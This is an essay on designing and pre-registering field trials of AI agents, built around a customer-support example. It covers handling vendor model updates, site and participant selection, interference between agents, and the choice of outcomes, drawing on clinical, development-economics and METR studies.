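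Vaccaro's argument is stronger, at least for field studies. The support firm's trial has the fixed cost that, by Horton's own reasoning, makes a registry work, but the firm can cheaply repeat the work before and after the trial. Beforehand, it can run last year's tickets through dozens of prompts overnight. Afterwards, it can regrade the stored transcripts under a new definition of "resolved", perhaps with different settings if a language model does the grading. If grading costs one cent a transcript, a new set of results for 50,000 tickets costs $500.

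The push-button alternative covers only part of a field study. If the firm shares transcripts with the personal details removed, outsiders can rerun the grading, which is a good reason to share them. But outsiders can't rerun the trial, because a different agent would have written different messages and nobody knows how the customers would have replied.

A firm can still search first and register afterwards. Vaccaro addresses this with the pilot history but acknowledges that dishonest researchers can lie about it. Commercial deployments allow an extra check because vendors usually charge by use, so the firm could publish the number of model calls it was billed for before registration. For example, ten thousand calls would be hard to reconcile with a declared history of two prompts and 50 test tickets.

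### What a live deployment adds

Vaccaro wrote the template for simulated experiments, in which the researcher controls everything the model receives. In a live deployment, customers write whatever they like, the product manual changes, and staff can overrule the agent. The plan therefore needs entries for permissions, supervision, training, and which tickets reach the agent. It should also describe the comparison arm, because giving the teams without the agent a better search tool in week 3, for example, in effect shrinks the treatment.

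The buyer of a finished product may also be unable to fill in some of the template's fields. If the support firm's vendor refuses to disclose the model version and settings, the plan should state which details are unknown and identify the agent by its release number and dates. A vendor might share the system prompt but object to publishing it because competitors would copy it or customers could use it to trick the agent. The firm can then publish a hash of the prompt, leave the text with the data office that holds the outcomes, and release it after the trial. Readers can check that the released text matches the hash.

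Medical researchers have worked on some of these problems for longer. *Guidelines for clinical trial protocols for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Cruz Rivera, Liu and colleagues, 2020) sets out SPIRIT-AI, a list of 15 items that a trial's protocol should cover in addition to the usual ones. Under SPIRIT-AI, researchers state which version of the AI they will use, whether earlier studies used the same one, and what has changed since. They also describe the expertise and training that users need, how the output will feed into decisions, what happens when the input is poor or missing, and how they will analyse the AI's errors. All of this applies to customer support with little change. For example, researchers would describe what happens when a ticket has no order number, as they would for a blurred scan in a medical trial.

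CONSORT-AI, the companion list for published results, appears in *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (2020). It also covers whether the AI system's version changed during the trial and, if so, what changed and why.

*Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, a review from August 2026, still includes both lists among the current guidelines. But they extend the 2013 and 2010 editions of the general guidelines for trials, which the *SPIRIT 2025 Statement* and the *CONSORT 2025 statement* have since replaced. A team writing a plan now should start from the 2025 editions and add the AI items. The experts who wrote the AI lists left out systems that keep learning during use because they knew of no real examples in health care. Newer guidelines cover generative AI, but *Reporting guidelines for studies involving generative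 artificial intelligence applications* (Huo, Collins and colleagues, 2025) advises researchers running randomized trials to keep using CONSORT alongside them.

Researchers often ignore the lists. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* (Ko, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 reports of medical trials, nearly all of which tested language models. Only nine cited CONSORT-AI, and only 17 (23%) fully reported the model's version. The standard was strict, since a report that named the model but didn't say whether it had changed during the trial would not have met it. Of the 72 reports that should have explained how the researchers handled poor input, none did so fully. The review also found that the lists themselves omit system prompts, model settings and how researchers accessed the model. Vaccaro's template covers most of what is missing, so the lists and the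 template are best used together.

### When the vendor changes the model

A 12-week trial may well outlast the version of the agent it started with. As Horton's first version notes, providers don't have to keep offering a particular model and can withdraw one at short notice, as in the 19-day withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The plan should therefore say what the researchers will do if the model changes. They have four main options.

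Researchers can freeze the agent, either by contracting for a dated version or by running a model with downloadable weights on the firm's own servers. This gives the clearest result because the treatment stays the same throughout, but the vendor may no longer sell that agent by the time the study appears. The firm also has to allow exceptions for security fixes and for updates to the facts the agent uses. If prices change in week 6, both the agent and the teams working without it need the new price list.

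Researchers can define the treatment as whatever version of the agent is current. This suits a firm deciding whether to subscribe, since subscribers get the updates too. The result is an average over the versions that ran during the study, weighted by how many tickets each one handled. But this definition lets a vendor who watches the transcripts tune the agent for this one client and call each adjustment an update. The plan should therefore accept only updates that the vendor releases to all its customers.

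Researchers can analyse each version's period separately, comparing teams using the agent with teams not using it in the same weeks. This controls for seasonal changes that affect both arms, but not for staff learning, because staff using the agent have had more practice by the time the new version arrives.

Finally, they can stop the study, which makes sense if the vendor withdraws the model with no close substitute, or if an update makes it a fundamentally different agent, for example by letting it phone customers. The plan has to list these conditions beforehand, and someone who has not seen the outcomes should apply them. Otherwise, a firm could stop because the results look good and justify it by calling an update "too large".

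### An update in week 5

Suppose that the support firm's vendor releases a new model at the start of week 5, and that the teams without the agent resolve 70% of tickets correctly throughout. The agent teams resolve 72% in weeks 1 to 4 and 77% in weeks 5 to 12. If the number of tickets is the same each week, their average is

(4 × 72 + 8 × 77) / 12 = 75.3%.

The firm could truthfully report that the agent raised the rate of correct resolutions by 2 percentage points (the version it registered), 5.3 points (the whole trial) or 7 points (the version on sale). A vendor would prefer to report the 7-point increase. If the plan doesn't specify which figure is the main result, the firm can choose after seeing all three.

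The estimates for the separate periods are also less precise. If random week-to-week variation were the only source of noise, the margin of error for a four-week estimate would be √(12/4) ≈ 1.7 times as wide as for the full 12 weeks. The margin still widens, but by less than that, because lasting differences between teams don't average out over time.

The rise from 72% to 77% doesn't show that the update helped, either, because it may have come from staff learning how to use the agent. To find out, the firm could give the update to ten randomly chosen agent teams in week 5 and to the other ten in week 9, if the vendor can run both versions at once. If the updated teams resolve 77% in weeks 5 to 8 and the others 75%, the update accounts for an estimated 2 points of the rise, and practice or other changes over time account for the remaining 3. With ten teams in each group, chance could easily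 produce a 2-point gap, so the firm should treat the comparison as exploratory.

For most firms, the best plan is to freeze the version if the vendor allows it and to base the main analysis on the full 12 weeks whatever happens. That analysis keeps all the teams and weeks the firm randomized. The firm can report estimates for each version as secondary results.

### Change control plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faces a similar problem with medical devices that contain AI. It clears a particular version of the software, but manufacturers want to keep improving it. Its solution is the predetermined change control plan, in which a manufacturer describes changes in advance. The manufacturer can then make the covered changes without a new application for each one, though some other modifications still require one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical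 Devices*).

The FDA's current non-binding guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends three parts: a description of the planned modifications; the method for developing, testing and introducing them; and an assessment of their impact. The December 2024 version also has sections on version control and on linking each modification to the steps for testing it.

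The support firm can borrow this structure. Its description of modifications would list the changes it expects, such as a new model, a corrected prompt or an updated manual. For the test, it could keep 2,000 of last year's tickets whose correct resolutions people have already established, and run them through the old and new versions before switching. At a success rate of about 70%, the standard error for each version is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 2,000), or 1.0 percentage point. If the errors of the two versions are independent, the firm can distinguish them when they differ by about 3 points. With only 200 tickets, the difference would have to be about 9 points.

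This test uses only old tickets, so the firm can act on the results without learning anything about the trial's outcomes. The firm should hide the tickets from the vendor, who could otherwise tune the agent to them. Repeating the test every Monday would also help catch unannounced updates. Any of the 12 weekly tests could raise a false alarm by chance, so the firm should rerun the test after a surprising result before acting on it. The test can't replace the trial, because old tickets can't show how customers would respond to the agent's replies.

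The FDA's model deals with whether a device stays safe and effective, and a change can pass that test while making it unclear what a trial has measured. The impact assessment in a study plan should therefore state how each kind of change affects the analysis. The support firm also depends on its vendor for updates, whereas a device manufacturer controls its own. The plan will work only if the contract obliges the vendor to give notice of changes. Ideally, it would also require the vendor to keep the old version running until the trial ends.

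### The plan's entry on the agent and changes to it

The support firm might write:

- **Model.** The vendor's release 4.2, running on the dated model version named in the attached file, with the settings listed there. The vendor has agreed to keep it available until 7 June, when the trial ends.
- **System prompt.** We publish the hash today. The data office holds the text and will release it with the results.
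- **Tools and permissions.** The agent can search orders and the product manual, reply to customers, and refund up to $50. Larger refunds need a team leader's approval.
- **Memory.** Off between tickets.
- **Limits and retries.** At most 30 steps and $0.40 per ticket. After a failure the agent retries once, then passes the ticket to a person. We record both attempts.
- **Staff.** Team leaders check one reply in 20, as they will after the trial. Both arms take the one-day course on handling tickets, and the agent teams get two more hours on the agent.
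- **Other arm.** The same manual and order system, without the agent. Both arms receive changes to the manual on the same day.
- **Development history.** We tried 11 system prompts and two models on old tickets, and chose the combination with the most correct resolutions. The vendor's bills show 26,400 model calls before registration.
- **Expected changes.** We accept security fixes at once. We accept a new model only if the vendor withdraws the current one, and only a version that it offers to all customers.
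- **Testing changes.** We run 2,000 old tickets, which the vendor has not seen, through the agent every Monday and before any switch. If the success rate moves by more than 3 points, we repeat the test. If the second test agrees, we record a new version.
- **Analysis after a change.** The main result covers all 12 weeks and all 40 teams as assigned. We also report each version's period separately, as a secondary result.
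- **Stopping because of a change.** We stop if the agent is unavailable for more than 14 days in a row, or if we can't prevent an update from giving it powers not listed above. The data office, which does not compare the arms before the trial ends, decides whether either condition applies. We report the results up to that date.
- **Change log.** We record the version that handled each ticket, and publish the date, reason and test results for every change.

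## Choosing sites, participants and the comparison

An agent that helps one firm may do nothing for another, because firms differ in their staff, customers and records. The size of the effect also depends on what the comparison group uses instead. The choices of site, participants and comparison can therefore each bias the result before the trial starts. Economists who run field experiments in poor countries have argued about such choices for more than twenty years, and most of their criticisms apply to agents too.

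### Sites that agree to a trial

Opower, an American company, mails households a report that compares their energy use with their neighbours' and suggests ways to save. By February 2013, 58 electric utilities had tested the reports in 111 randomized trials covering 8.6 million households. Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, checked whether the results of the early trials could have predicted those of the later ones.

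Allcott had detailed data on 508,000 households from the first ten trials and adjusted for differences between them and the households at later sites. The predictions for the next 101 trials were still 0.41 to 0.66 percentage points too high. That error is between a fifth and a third of the typical saving, which was around 2% according to press reports.

The early sites were unusual in several ways. Utilities in wealthy, environmentally minded areas adopted the reports sooner, and their customers responded more. Many utilities started with the households that used the most energy, which had the most to save, and added others later. For-profit utilities mostly waited until others had shown that the reports worked, and then achieved smaller savings.

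None of this means that the first ten trials were badly run. Random assignment within a site has no influence on which sites join. Let τ be the effect of the treatment on one household or team, let D show whether it belongs to a site in the study, and let X stand for everything the researchers have recorded about it. Results carry over to other sites only if

D ⊥ τ | X,

which means that, among households or teams with the same recorded traits, those in the study do not gain more or less than those outside it. The condition is about gains, not quality. A host firm can have better staff than its competitors without biasing the forecast, as long as the agent helps good and ordinary staff equally.

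Allcott gives examples from other fields. In an evaluation of American job-training programmes, researchers approached 200 sites and 16 agreed to take part. Two large trials of an operation on the carotid artery in the neck admitted only experienced hospitals and surgeons with low death rates. Use of the operation nearly doubled after the trials, although death rates were significantly higher at hospitals outside them.

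AI vendors have good reasons to pick favourable sites. A vendor looking for a host will naturally think first of clients with tidy product manuals and enthusiastic managers. Suppose the support firm's vendor asks 12 clients to host a trial and three agree. If the agent would raise correct resolutions by 6 percentage points at each of those three and by 2 points at each of the other nine, trials at the three hosts will show a gain of 6 points, while the average client would gain

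(3 × 6 + 9 × 2) / 12 = 3 points.

A list of the clients that declined shows readers that most did. If it also gives those clients' size and the kind of tickets they handle, readers can see how unusual the hosts are, though not what the agent would have done for the clients that declined.

Allcott found that randomized results from other Opower sites were still a better guide to a site's effect than non-randomized estimates from the site itself. A firm that distrusts a randomized trial from another site therefore won't necessarily get a better estimate by comparing its own figures before and after it bought the agent.

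### When a different organisation runs the programme

Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya*, tested whether a programme that works when run by a charity still works when run by a government. Earlier trials had found that pupils learned more when schools hired extra teachers on short contracts. The researchers randomly assigned 64 state primary schools to receive a contract teacher through the charity World Vision, 64 to receive one through the Kenyan government, and 64 to receive none.

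In the charity's schools, test scores rose by about 0.18 standard deviations, which would move an average pupil from the 50th to about the 57th percentile. In the government's schools, the effect was indistinguishable from zero, although the contracts were the same. Differences between the teachers explained little of the gap. The government paid salaries later and visited schools less often than the charity did. It was also about to hire 18,000 contract teachers nationwide, which provoked the teachers' union into demanding permanent jobs for them. Bold and colleagues tentatively suggest that teachers under government management therefore stopped believing that their jobs depended on their performance.

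In the 2020 paper *How Much Can We Generalize from Impact Evaluations?*, Vivalt found a similar pattern in results from 635 papers on 20 types of development programme. Effects varied widely between studies, and government-run programmes had smaller effects than those run by charities or academics, even after adjusting for sample size.

In a trial of an AI agent, the vendor's engineers play the charity's role. They may spend weeks connecting the agent to the order system and correcting its mistakes, while later customers may get only a login and a help page. The researchers should decide in advance how much help the vendor can give, and log the hours. A large firm could also let the vendor install the agent for some teams and its own IT staff install it for others. Bold and colleagues also defend experiments this way, arguing that their trial found the obstacle to scaling up because they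 had randomly assigned who ran the programme.

*Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials* (Deaton and Cartwright, 2018) raises a more general objection. A treatment usually works only when certain other conditions, which the paper calls support factors, are present. A trial gives the average effect for the mix of conditions at its own site, which is a poor guide to sites with a different mix. Suppose the support agent raises correct resolutions by 10 points for products with an up-to-date manual and does nothing for the rest. A firm where half the tickets concern products with up-to-date manuals will find an effect of 5 points. The effect will be 9 points at a firm where the share is 90%, and 1 point where it is 10%. All three results would be correct, but averaging them wouldn't help a fourth firm that didn't know why the agent worked.

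Experimenters can fairly reply that this problem affects every kind of evidence, including case studies and before-and-after comparisons. But they can partly address it with little effort. Before the trial, they can list the conditions they think the agent needs, such as a current manual, and measure them at the site. Other firms can then check whether they meet those conditions.

### Who refuses to take part: METR's two trials

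Two trials by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, show how the choice of participants and tasks can spoil a well-designed comparison.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks they wanted to do, averaging two hours each. For each task, the researchers used a simulated coin flip to decide whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool they liked, or none, and most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They could use no generative AI on the other tasks.

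Assigning tasks rather than people meant that every developer worked under both conditions, so differences in skill between developers mattered less. Fixing the task list first was also important. Earlier studies had counted lines of code or finished pieces of work, and AI can increase both without anyone getting more done, for example by writing longer code. Becker and colleagues instead measured the change in the time a task took:

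S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI not allowed) − 1.

Tasks took 19% longer with AI (S = +19%). The confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from +2% to +39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Economists had predicted a cut of 39%, and machine-learning experts a cut of 38%.

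The researchers cautioned that the result did not show that AI was useless in other settings, or that later models would fail to speed up the same developers. The second caution was wise, because coding tools have improved a lot since then.

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and more developers. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why they don't trust the results. The trial had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took an estimated 18% less time for the returning developers (interval −38% to +9%) and 4% less for the new ones (−15% to +9%), and both intervals include zero.

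The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join a study that would ban it for half of their tasks. Among those who did join, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably led more developers to refuse.

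The coin flip still gave a fair comparison for the tasks that developers submitted, but AI helped least on those tasks. Suppose AI cuts the time for submitted tasks by 10% and for withheld tasks by 60%, and withheld tasks would take up 40% of developers' working time without AI. The true saving is then 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 60% = 30%, but a trial of the submitted tasks would find 10%. This is why METR believes its estimates are probably too low.

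Other problems arose after random assignment, and these are worse in principle because they damage the comparison itself. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of the tasks without AI. If developers abandon the longest tasks only in the arm without AI, the tasks left in that arm will be the quick ones, and AI will look less useful than it is.

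Developers also found it hard to record their time when they ran several agents at once. A developer might spend 20 minutes instructing an agent and then do something else for an hour while it works, which could count as 20 minutes or 80. The researchers need a rule for this before the trial. Minutes of human attention and minutes until the task is done are both reasonable outcomes, but using an agent can reduce one while increasing the other.

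METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it bases this mostly on conversations with developers and calls the trial's data very weak evidence of how much. An outside analysis of the same data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), estimated a time saving of 6% overall and 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour. The 12% is exploratory, because TFD reports trying several cut-offs and keeping one that gave a large difference. Assuming that half of the work was missing from the data and that AI helped most with that half, TFD estimated a saving of about 20%.

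Asking workers directly isn't enough, though it is easier than any of this, because the developers in the first trial were wrong even about whether AI made them faster or slower. The same doubt applies to a METR survey of 349 technical workers in May 2026, in which the typical respondent thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.4 to 2.

### What to compare the agent with

If people won't work without AI, researchers can compare a new system with an older one. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of this design. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a program for training a language model run faster. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a speed-up of about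 1.8 times.

This design avoids both kinds of refusal, because everyone gets an AI and nobody can withhold a task when all participants are given the same one. However, the researchers chose that task, and a single optimization problem may not resemble the rest of a researcher's work. The result is also narrower, since a firm with no AI couldn't use it to estimate what it would gain from Fable 5.

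Researchers can choose between at least three comparisons, and each suits a different decision:

- Staff with the agent against staff without any AI. This suits research on how AI affects jobs, but it is increasingly hard to arrange.
- The new agent against the AI tools that staff already use. This is usually what a buyer needs to know.
- The agent alone against a human worker, as in the voice-interview trial. This suits a firm that is thinking of handing over the whole task.

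A vendor can make its agent look more effective by choosing a weaker comparison arm, so the plan should state which AI tools that arm may use. "Teams without the agent" is too vague, because those teams may have a good chatbot, a bad one or none. Staff may also use a chatbot secretly. If half of the staff in the comparison arm paste their tickets into a public chatbot that is as helpful as the agent, the trial will find only about half of the agent's effect. The researchers should therefore ask staff anonymously at the end of the trial which AI tools they used.

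Even when the comparison is clear, an agent may change which tasks people do. *Task Substitution and Uplift*, also published by METR in May 2026, separates AI's effect on the tasks people used to do from its effects on the tasks they do now and on the value of their work. These effects can differ a lot. Support staff with an agent might start writing to customers before they complain, which would improve the service but not the share of tickets correctly resolved. Researchers can keep the share of original tickets correctly resolved as the main measure and record new kinds of work separately.

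Staff who decline to use the agent are still counted in their assigned arm, and so are customers who ask for a person. Suppose staff use the agent on only 60% of the tickets in their arm, and the share of tickets resolved correctly is 3 percentage points higher in that arm than in the other. Those 3 points are what the firm gained by offering the agent. If the agent had no effect on the other 40% of tickets, and the other arm had no access to it, the gain on tickets where staff used it was 3 / 0.6 = 5 points. The first of these assumptions often fails, because an agent that handles some of a worker's tickets leaves the worker more time for the rest.

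### When one person's agent affects someone else

The usual comparison of two arms assumes that treating one person does not affect anyone else's outcome. Statisticians call a violation of this assumption interference.

The best-known example is Miguel and Kremer's *Worms* (2004), which studied a programme that gave deworming drugs to pupils in 75 Kenyan schools. Schools joined the programme in random order. Absence fell by about a quarter in the treated schools. Children who hadn't taken the drugs also benefited, in those schools and in others nearby, because treated children stopped spreading the worms. A 2015 reanalysis found coding errors that weakened the evidence for benefits at more distant schools. If the researchers had assigned the drugs child by child within each school, the untreated children would have improved too, and the drugs would have looked less effective than they were.

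The error can also go the other way and make a programme look better than it is. In a 2013 experiment on help for young graduates looking for work in France, Crépon and colleagues randomly assigned each of 235 local labour markets a share of job seekers to be offered help (none, a quarter, half, three-quarters or all). They then randomly chose which individuals would get the offer. After eight months, those who had been offered help were more likely to have a stable job than those who hadn't. But part of this gain came from displacing other job seekers from the same vacancies, and the programme had very little net benefit. If the experiment had randomised only individuals, the displaced job seekers would have been part of the baseline, and the programme would have looked like a success.

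Agents that deal with each other on people's behalf make interference almost unavoidable. *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which 69 Anthropic employees let Claude agents trade their belongings for a week. Claude first interviewed each person about what they wanted to sell and buy. The agents then posted offers and haggled without consulting anyone. In the market where employees actually exchanged the goods, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

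Anthropic ran three more copies of the market as research. In two of the four, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of being represented by the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. People with Opus made about two more deals on average than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median price was $12, so these were large differences.

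Upgrading to Opus gains a user a couple of dollars a deal, but only while other people have worse agents, because the buyer pays whatever the seller gains. If every Haiku agent were replaced by Opus, and the two effects simply added up, the average price would change by only 2.68 − 2.45 = $0.23. The buyers' better agents would cancel almost all of what the sellers gained from theirs.

The raw prices show the same dependence. Opus sellers got $24.18 on average from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. The $5.55 gap probably overstates the effect, since the two kinds of pair may have traded different items, and comparing the same items gives a smaller effect.

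Everyone in the study worked for Anthropic and had volunteered, so the amounts may not apply elsewhere. The study also had only two markets of each kind, which is too few to show how a whole market changes when everyone has a better agent. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, talked to Claude for about five minutes about their taste, and sent an agent to trade for them. The researchers then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions to compare whole markets. The choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did.

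They could do this because the people took no part in the trading after the chat ended. A support firm can't re-run what its customers do, so it has to limit interference by choosing what to assign.

### Choosing the unit to assign

The unit of assignment is whatever the random draw assigns to one arm or the other: a ticket, a worker, a team, an office or a whole firm. Smaller units are more numerous, which makes the estimate more precise, but they are also more likely to affect each other.

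Suppose the support firm assigns individual tickets, so that every worker handles some with the agent and some without. If the firm didn't use the agent at all, workers would resolve 70% of tickets correctly. With the agent, they resolve 75% of the tickets assigned to it, and because they are less busy, they also resolve 72% of the others. The firm would report an effect of 75 − 72 = 3 points, although the agent raised the rate by 5 points on the tickets assigned to it and by 2 points on the rest. Something similar happened on Taobao, where ratings rose on the chats that the agent didn't handle.

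Assigning whole teams solves this problem, because the benefits of spare time stay within the team. It fails if teams share a queue, because teams with the agent may clear the easy tickets quickly and leave the hard ones to the other teams. Part of the agent's apparent benefit will then come from the other teams doing worse, much as with the graduates in France. The firm should give each team its own queue and randomly allocate tickets between the queues or, if it can't, assign whole offices.

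A good rule is to choose the smallest unit that contains most of the spillover. Larger units make the estimate less precise, because workers in a team tend to have similar results. METR considered assigning developers instead of tasks for its next trial. That would stop developers from withholding tasks they might have to do without AI, but it would need more participants, and developers who dislike working without AI half the time would dislike it even more full-time.

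### People who know they are being studied

People may work harder because someone is watching. This is often called the Hawthorne effect, after experiments at an American factory in the 1920s. Levitt and List reanalyzed the original data in 2011 and didn't find the famous pattern, only hints of a subtler effect.

Household surveys provide better evidence. In a 2011 paper, Zwane and colleagues randomly chose which households to survey in five field studies, then used other records to see what people did. Being surveyed made people more likely to treat their water or take up medical insurance in the three health studies, but made no detectable difference to borrowing in the two studies of small loans.

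If observation raises performance equally in both arms, the effect cancels out in the comparison. It becomes a problem when one arm is observed more than the other. Teams with a new agent tend to get visits from managers and vendor engineers, and may try harder for a few weeks because the agent is new. Teams without it may feel passed over, or try to prove that they can manage without it. The firm can reduce the difference by giving both arms the same surveys and visits, and by using records that the ticket system already collects. Participants in Project Deal couldn't react to which model represented them because they didn't know, but support staff will always know whether they have an agent.

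### Larger experiments and narrower claims

Muralidharan and Niehaus accept many of these criticisms in *Experimentation at Scale* (2017) and argue that the answer is larger experiments. They recommend drawing sites from the whole population the policy is meant for, treating enough people to test the programme at the size it would have in practice, and assigning treatment by areas large enough to contain spillovers. They had done this in India, where they helped randomize the introduction of new welfare payment cards across 157 subdistricts with about 20 million people. The government ran the programme, so the study measured what a government could achieve.

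Few firms testing an agent could do anything comparable, but large vendors could. A vendor with several hundred clients usually releases new features to them in stages. If it randomized the order and agreed beforehand with its clients to share outcomes, it would have a trial on ordinary customers at little extra cost. Clients could still refuse, so the vendor would have to report how many did.

Everyone else should make a smaller claim. Before they have results, the researchers can write the sentence they expect to publish and name the population in it: "In written English-language tickets at one firm, teams with the agent resolved more tickets correctly than teams with their usual tools." If the press release later says that the agent "improves customer service", readers can see how much broader the vendor's claim is.

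### The plan's entry on sites, participants and the comparison

For the support firm:

- **How we chose the site.** The vendor asked 12 clients to host the trial. Three agreed, and we were the only one with more than 20 teams. The attached table gives the size and ticket volume of all 12, without names, and the reasons that the nine gave for declining.
- **Teams.** We have 42 support teams. Two ran the pilot, and all the other 40 take part. Team leaders could neither volunteer nor decline.
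- **Tickets.** All written tickets in English that arrive between 15 March and 7 June. We exclude telephone calls, which the agent can't handle.
- **Unit assigned.** The team. The data office drew 20 teams for each arm on 1 March. Workers who change teams count with the team they were in on that date.
- **Comparison.** Staff with the agent against staff without it. Both arms keep the writing assistant that they have used since last year. Public chatbots are against company rules in both, and an anonymous survey in June will ask who used them.
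- **Refusals and non-use.** Staff may decline to use the agent, and customers may ask for a person. Their tickets stay in the arm to which we assigned the team. We report the share of tickets on which staff used the agent.
- **Unfinished tickets.** Tickets still open on 21 June count as not correctly resolved, in both arms.
- **Vendor's help.** Up to 40 hours of installation before 15 March, and afterwards only the support that every client gets. We log the hours.
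- **Spillovers.** Each team has its own queue, and the system allocates new tickets at random. We log every ticket that moves between teams and report how many crossed from one arm to the other.
- **Observation.** Both arms get the same two surveys and the same number of visits from managers.
- **Conditions the agent may need.** An up-to-date manual. Before the trial, we recorded which products have one.
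- **Population.** The claim covers written English-language tickets at this firm, with release 4.2 of the agent. We make no claim about the vendor's other clients.

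## Choosing outcomes and sample size

The support firm expects to report that teams with the agent "resolved more tickets correctly", but two honest analysts could calculate different shares of correctly resolved tickets from the same data. Suppose graders read 100 of one team's tickets. The team answered 76 correctly, but six of those customers came back with the same problem. Ten other customers stopped replying halfway through, and 14 got a wrong answer. An analyst who counts the six as failures gets 70%, and one who counts them as successes gets 76%. Leaving out the customers who stopped replying raises these figures to 70/90 = 78% and 76/90 = 84%. The choice of definition moves the result by up to 14 percentage points, which is more than most agents could plausibly add.

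### Defining the primary outcome

An outcome definition is precise enough if two outsiders with the plan and the data would compute the same number. It has to specify the measure, the time window, the unit, how missing data are handled, and which direction counts as success.

The firm could count a ticket as correctly resolved if a grader finds the answer right under company policy and the customer doesn't return with the same problem within the time window. A window of 14 days from each ticket's arrival gives every ticket the same time to be resolved or reopened. If the firm instead checked every ticket on 21 June, a ticket from 15 March would have had 14 weeks and one from 7 June only two.

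The choice of unit, ticket or team, matters because teams handle different numbers of tickets. If one team resolves 80% of 900 tickets and another resolves 40% of 100, the resolution rate is 76% across all tickets but 60% when averaged across the two teams. The first figure describes the typical customer's experience and the second the typical team's. Either is reasonable, but the firm has to pick one.

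Missing data can create a false effect. Suppose each arm resolves 70 of 100 tickets correctly, but 20 customers give up in the agent arm and only 10 in the other. If the firm counts those customers as failures, the arms are equal. If it drops them, the agent arm scores 70/80 = 87.5% and the other arm 70/90 = 77.8%, so the agent appears almost 10 points better only because more of its customers gave up.

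More correct resolutions are clearly better, but changes in other measures can be harder to interpret. Shorter chats may mean faster help or rushed help, and an agent that passes more tickets to a person may be weak or sensibly cautious. A measure shouldn't be the primary outcome if the researchers can't say beforehand whether an increase would be good or bad.

The plan should also name a fallback in case the measure stops working. Hours per task stopped working as a measure for Becker and colleagues once developers began running several agents at once.

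### Why intermediate outcomes mislead

An intermediate outcome is a step towards the result that people care about. Researchers like intermediate outcomes because they show effects quickly and are easy to count, but an agent can speed up one step without improving the result.

*Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (Anthropic, 7 December 2026) shows why the choice of outcome matters. In March 2026, Anthropic recruited social scientists who did not yet use coding agents and randomly gave 400 of them two months of free access to Claude Code. It then surveyed them and a control group over six months. The researchers with access started 14% more empirical projects but had not submitted or posted more papers. Anthropic reported both findings. A vendor whose plan did not fix the outcome in advance could have reported only the first, as a 14% gain in research.

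The trial would need a longer follow-up to show whether the extra projects become papers, because six months is a short time for a social scientist to take a project from an idea to a paper. The free access also changed working habits only modestly. Of those who received it, 42% used AI for analysis, compared with 35% of the control group.

Even when a study measures a final outcome, its comparison can mislead if the groups already differed. In Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026), a survey of 1,260 researchers, those who used coding agents posted more working papers. But researchers at top universities were 40% more likely than others to use agents, and they may well have published more even without them.

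AI coding agents can increase the amount of code a firm writes without a similar increase in finished tasks. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times, using records from the analytics company Jellyfish. In the August version of the paper, coding agents raised the number of lines of code by 30% and the number of pull requests (batches of code submitted for review) by 23%. The number of resolved tasks, meaning those whose code is in use, did not rise significantly, and the estimates ruled out a gain of more than 12%. The extra code was waiting for review. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the changes.

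Tasks might also have become bigger, and counting them would miss that growth. Chen and Stratton therefore predicted how long each task would take an engineer, and found that the average predicted time did not change.

A November revision of the paper added five months of data. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, reports that the revision covers 655 firms and puts the rise in code at 44% and the rise in resolved tasks at a borderline significant 13.7%. Code review remained a bottleneck, with the time from submitting code to getting approval rising by 56%. The 13.7% estimate is above the 12% ceiling from August. The agents may have improved in the meantime, but the change shows how much a conclusion can depend on when the data end, which is why a plan should fix that date.

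*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found the same pattern with different data. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, AI tools raised developers' coding activity by up to 180%, the number of projects by 50% and the number of releases by 30%. More new apps appeared in app stores, but total app use did not increase.

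Demirer and colleagues explain this with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A simplified version of such a model shows how strong the limit is. Give coding (C) and human review (R) equal weight, and set both to 1 at the start:

output = (½ C⁻³ + ½ R⁻³)^(−1/3).

The exponent is −3 because the elasticity is 0.25, and 1 − 1/0.25 = −3. If coding rises by 180%, to 2.8, and review stays at 1, output rises by only 24%. Infinitely fast coding would raise it by 26%.

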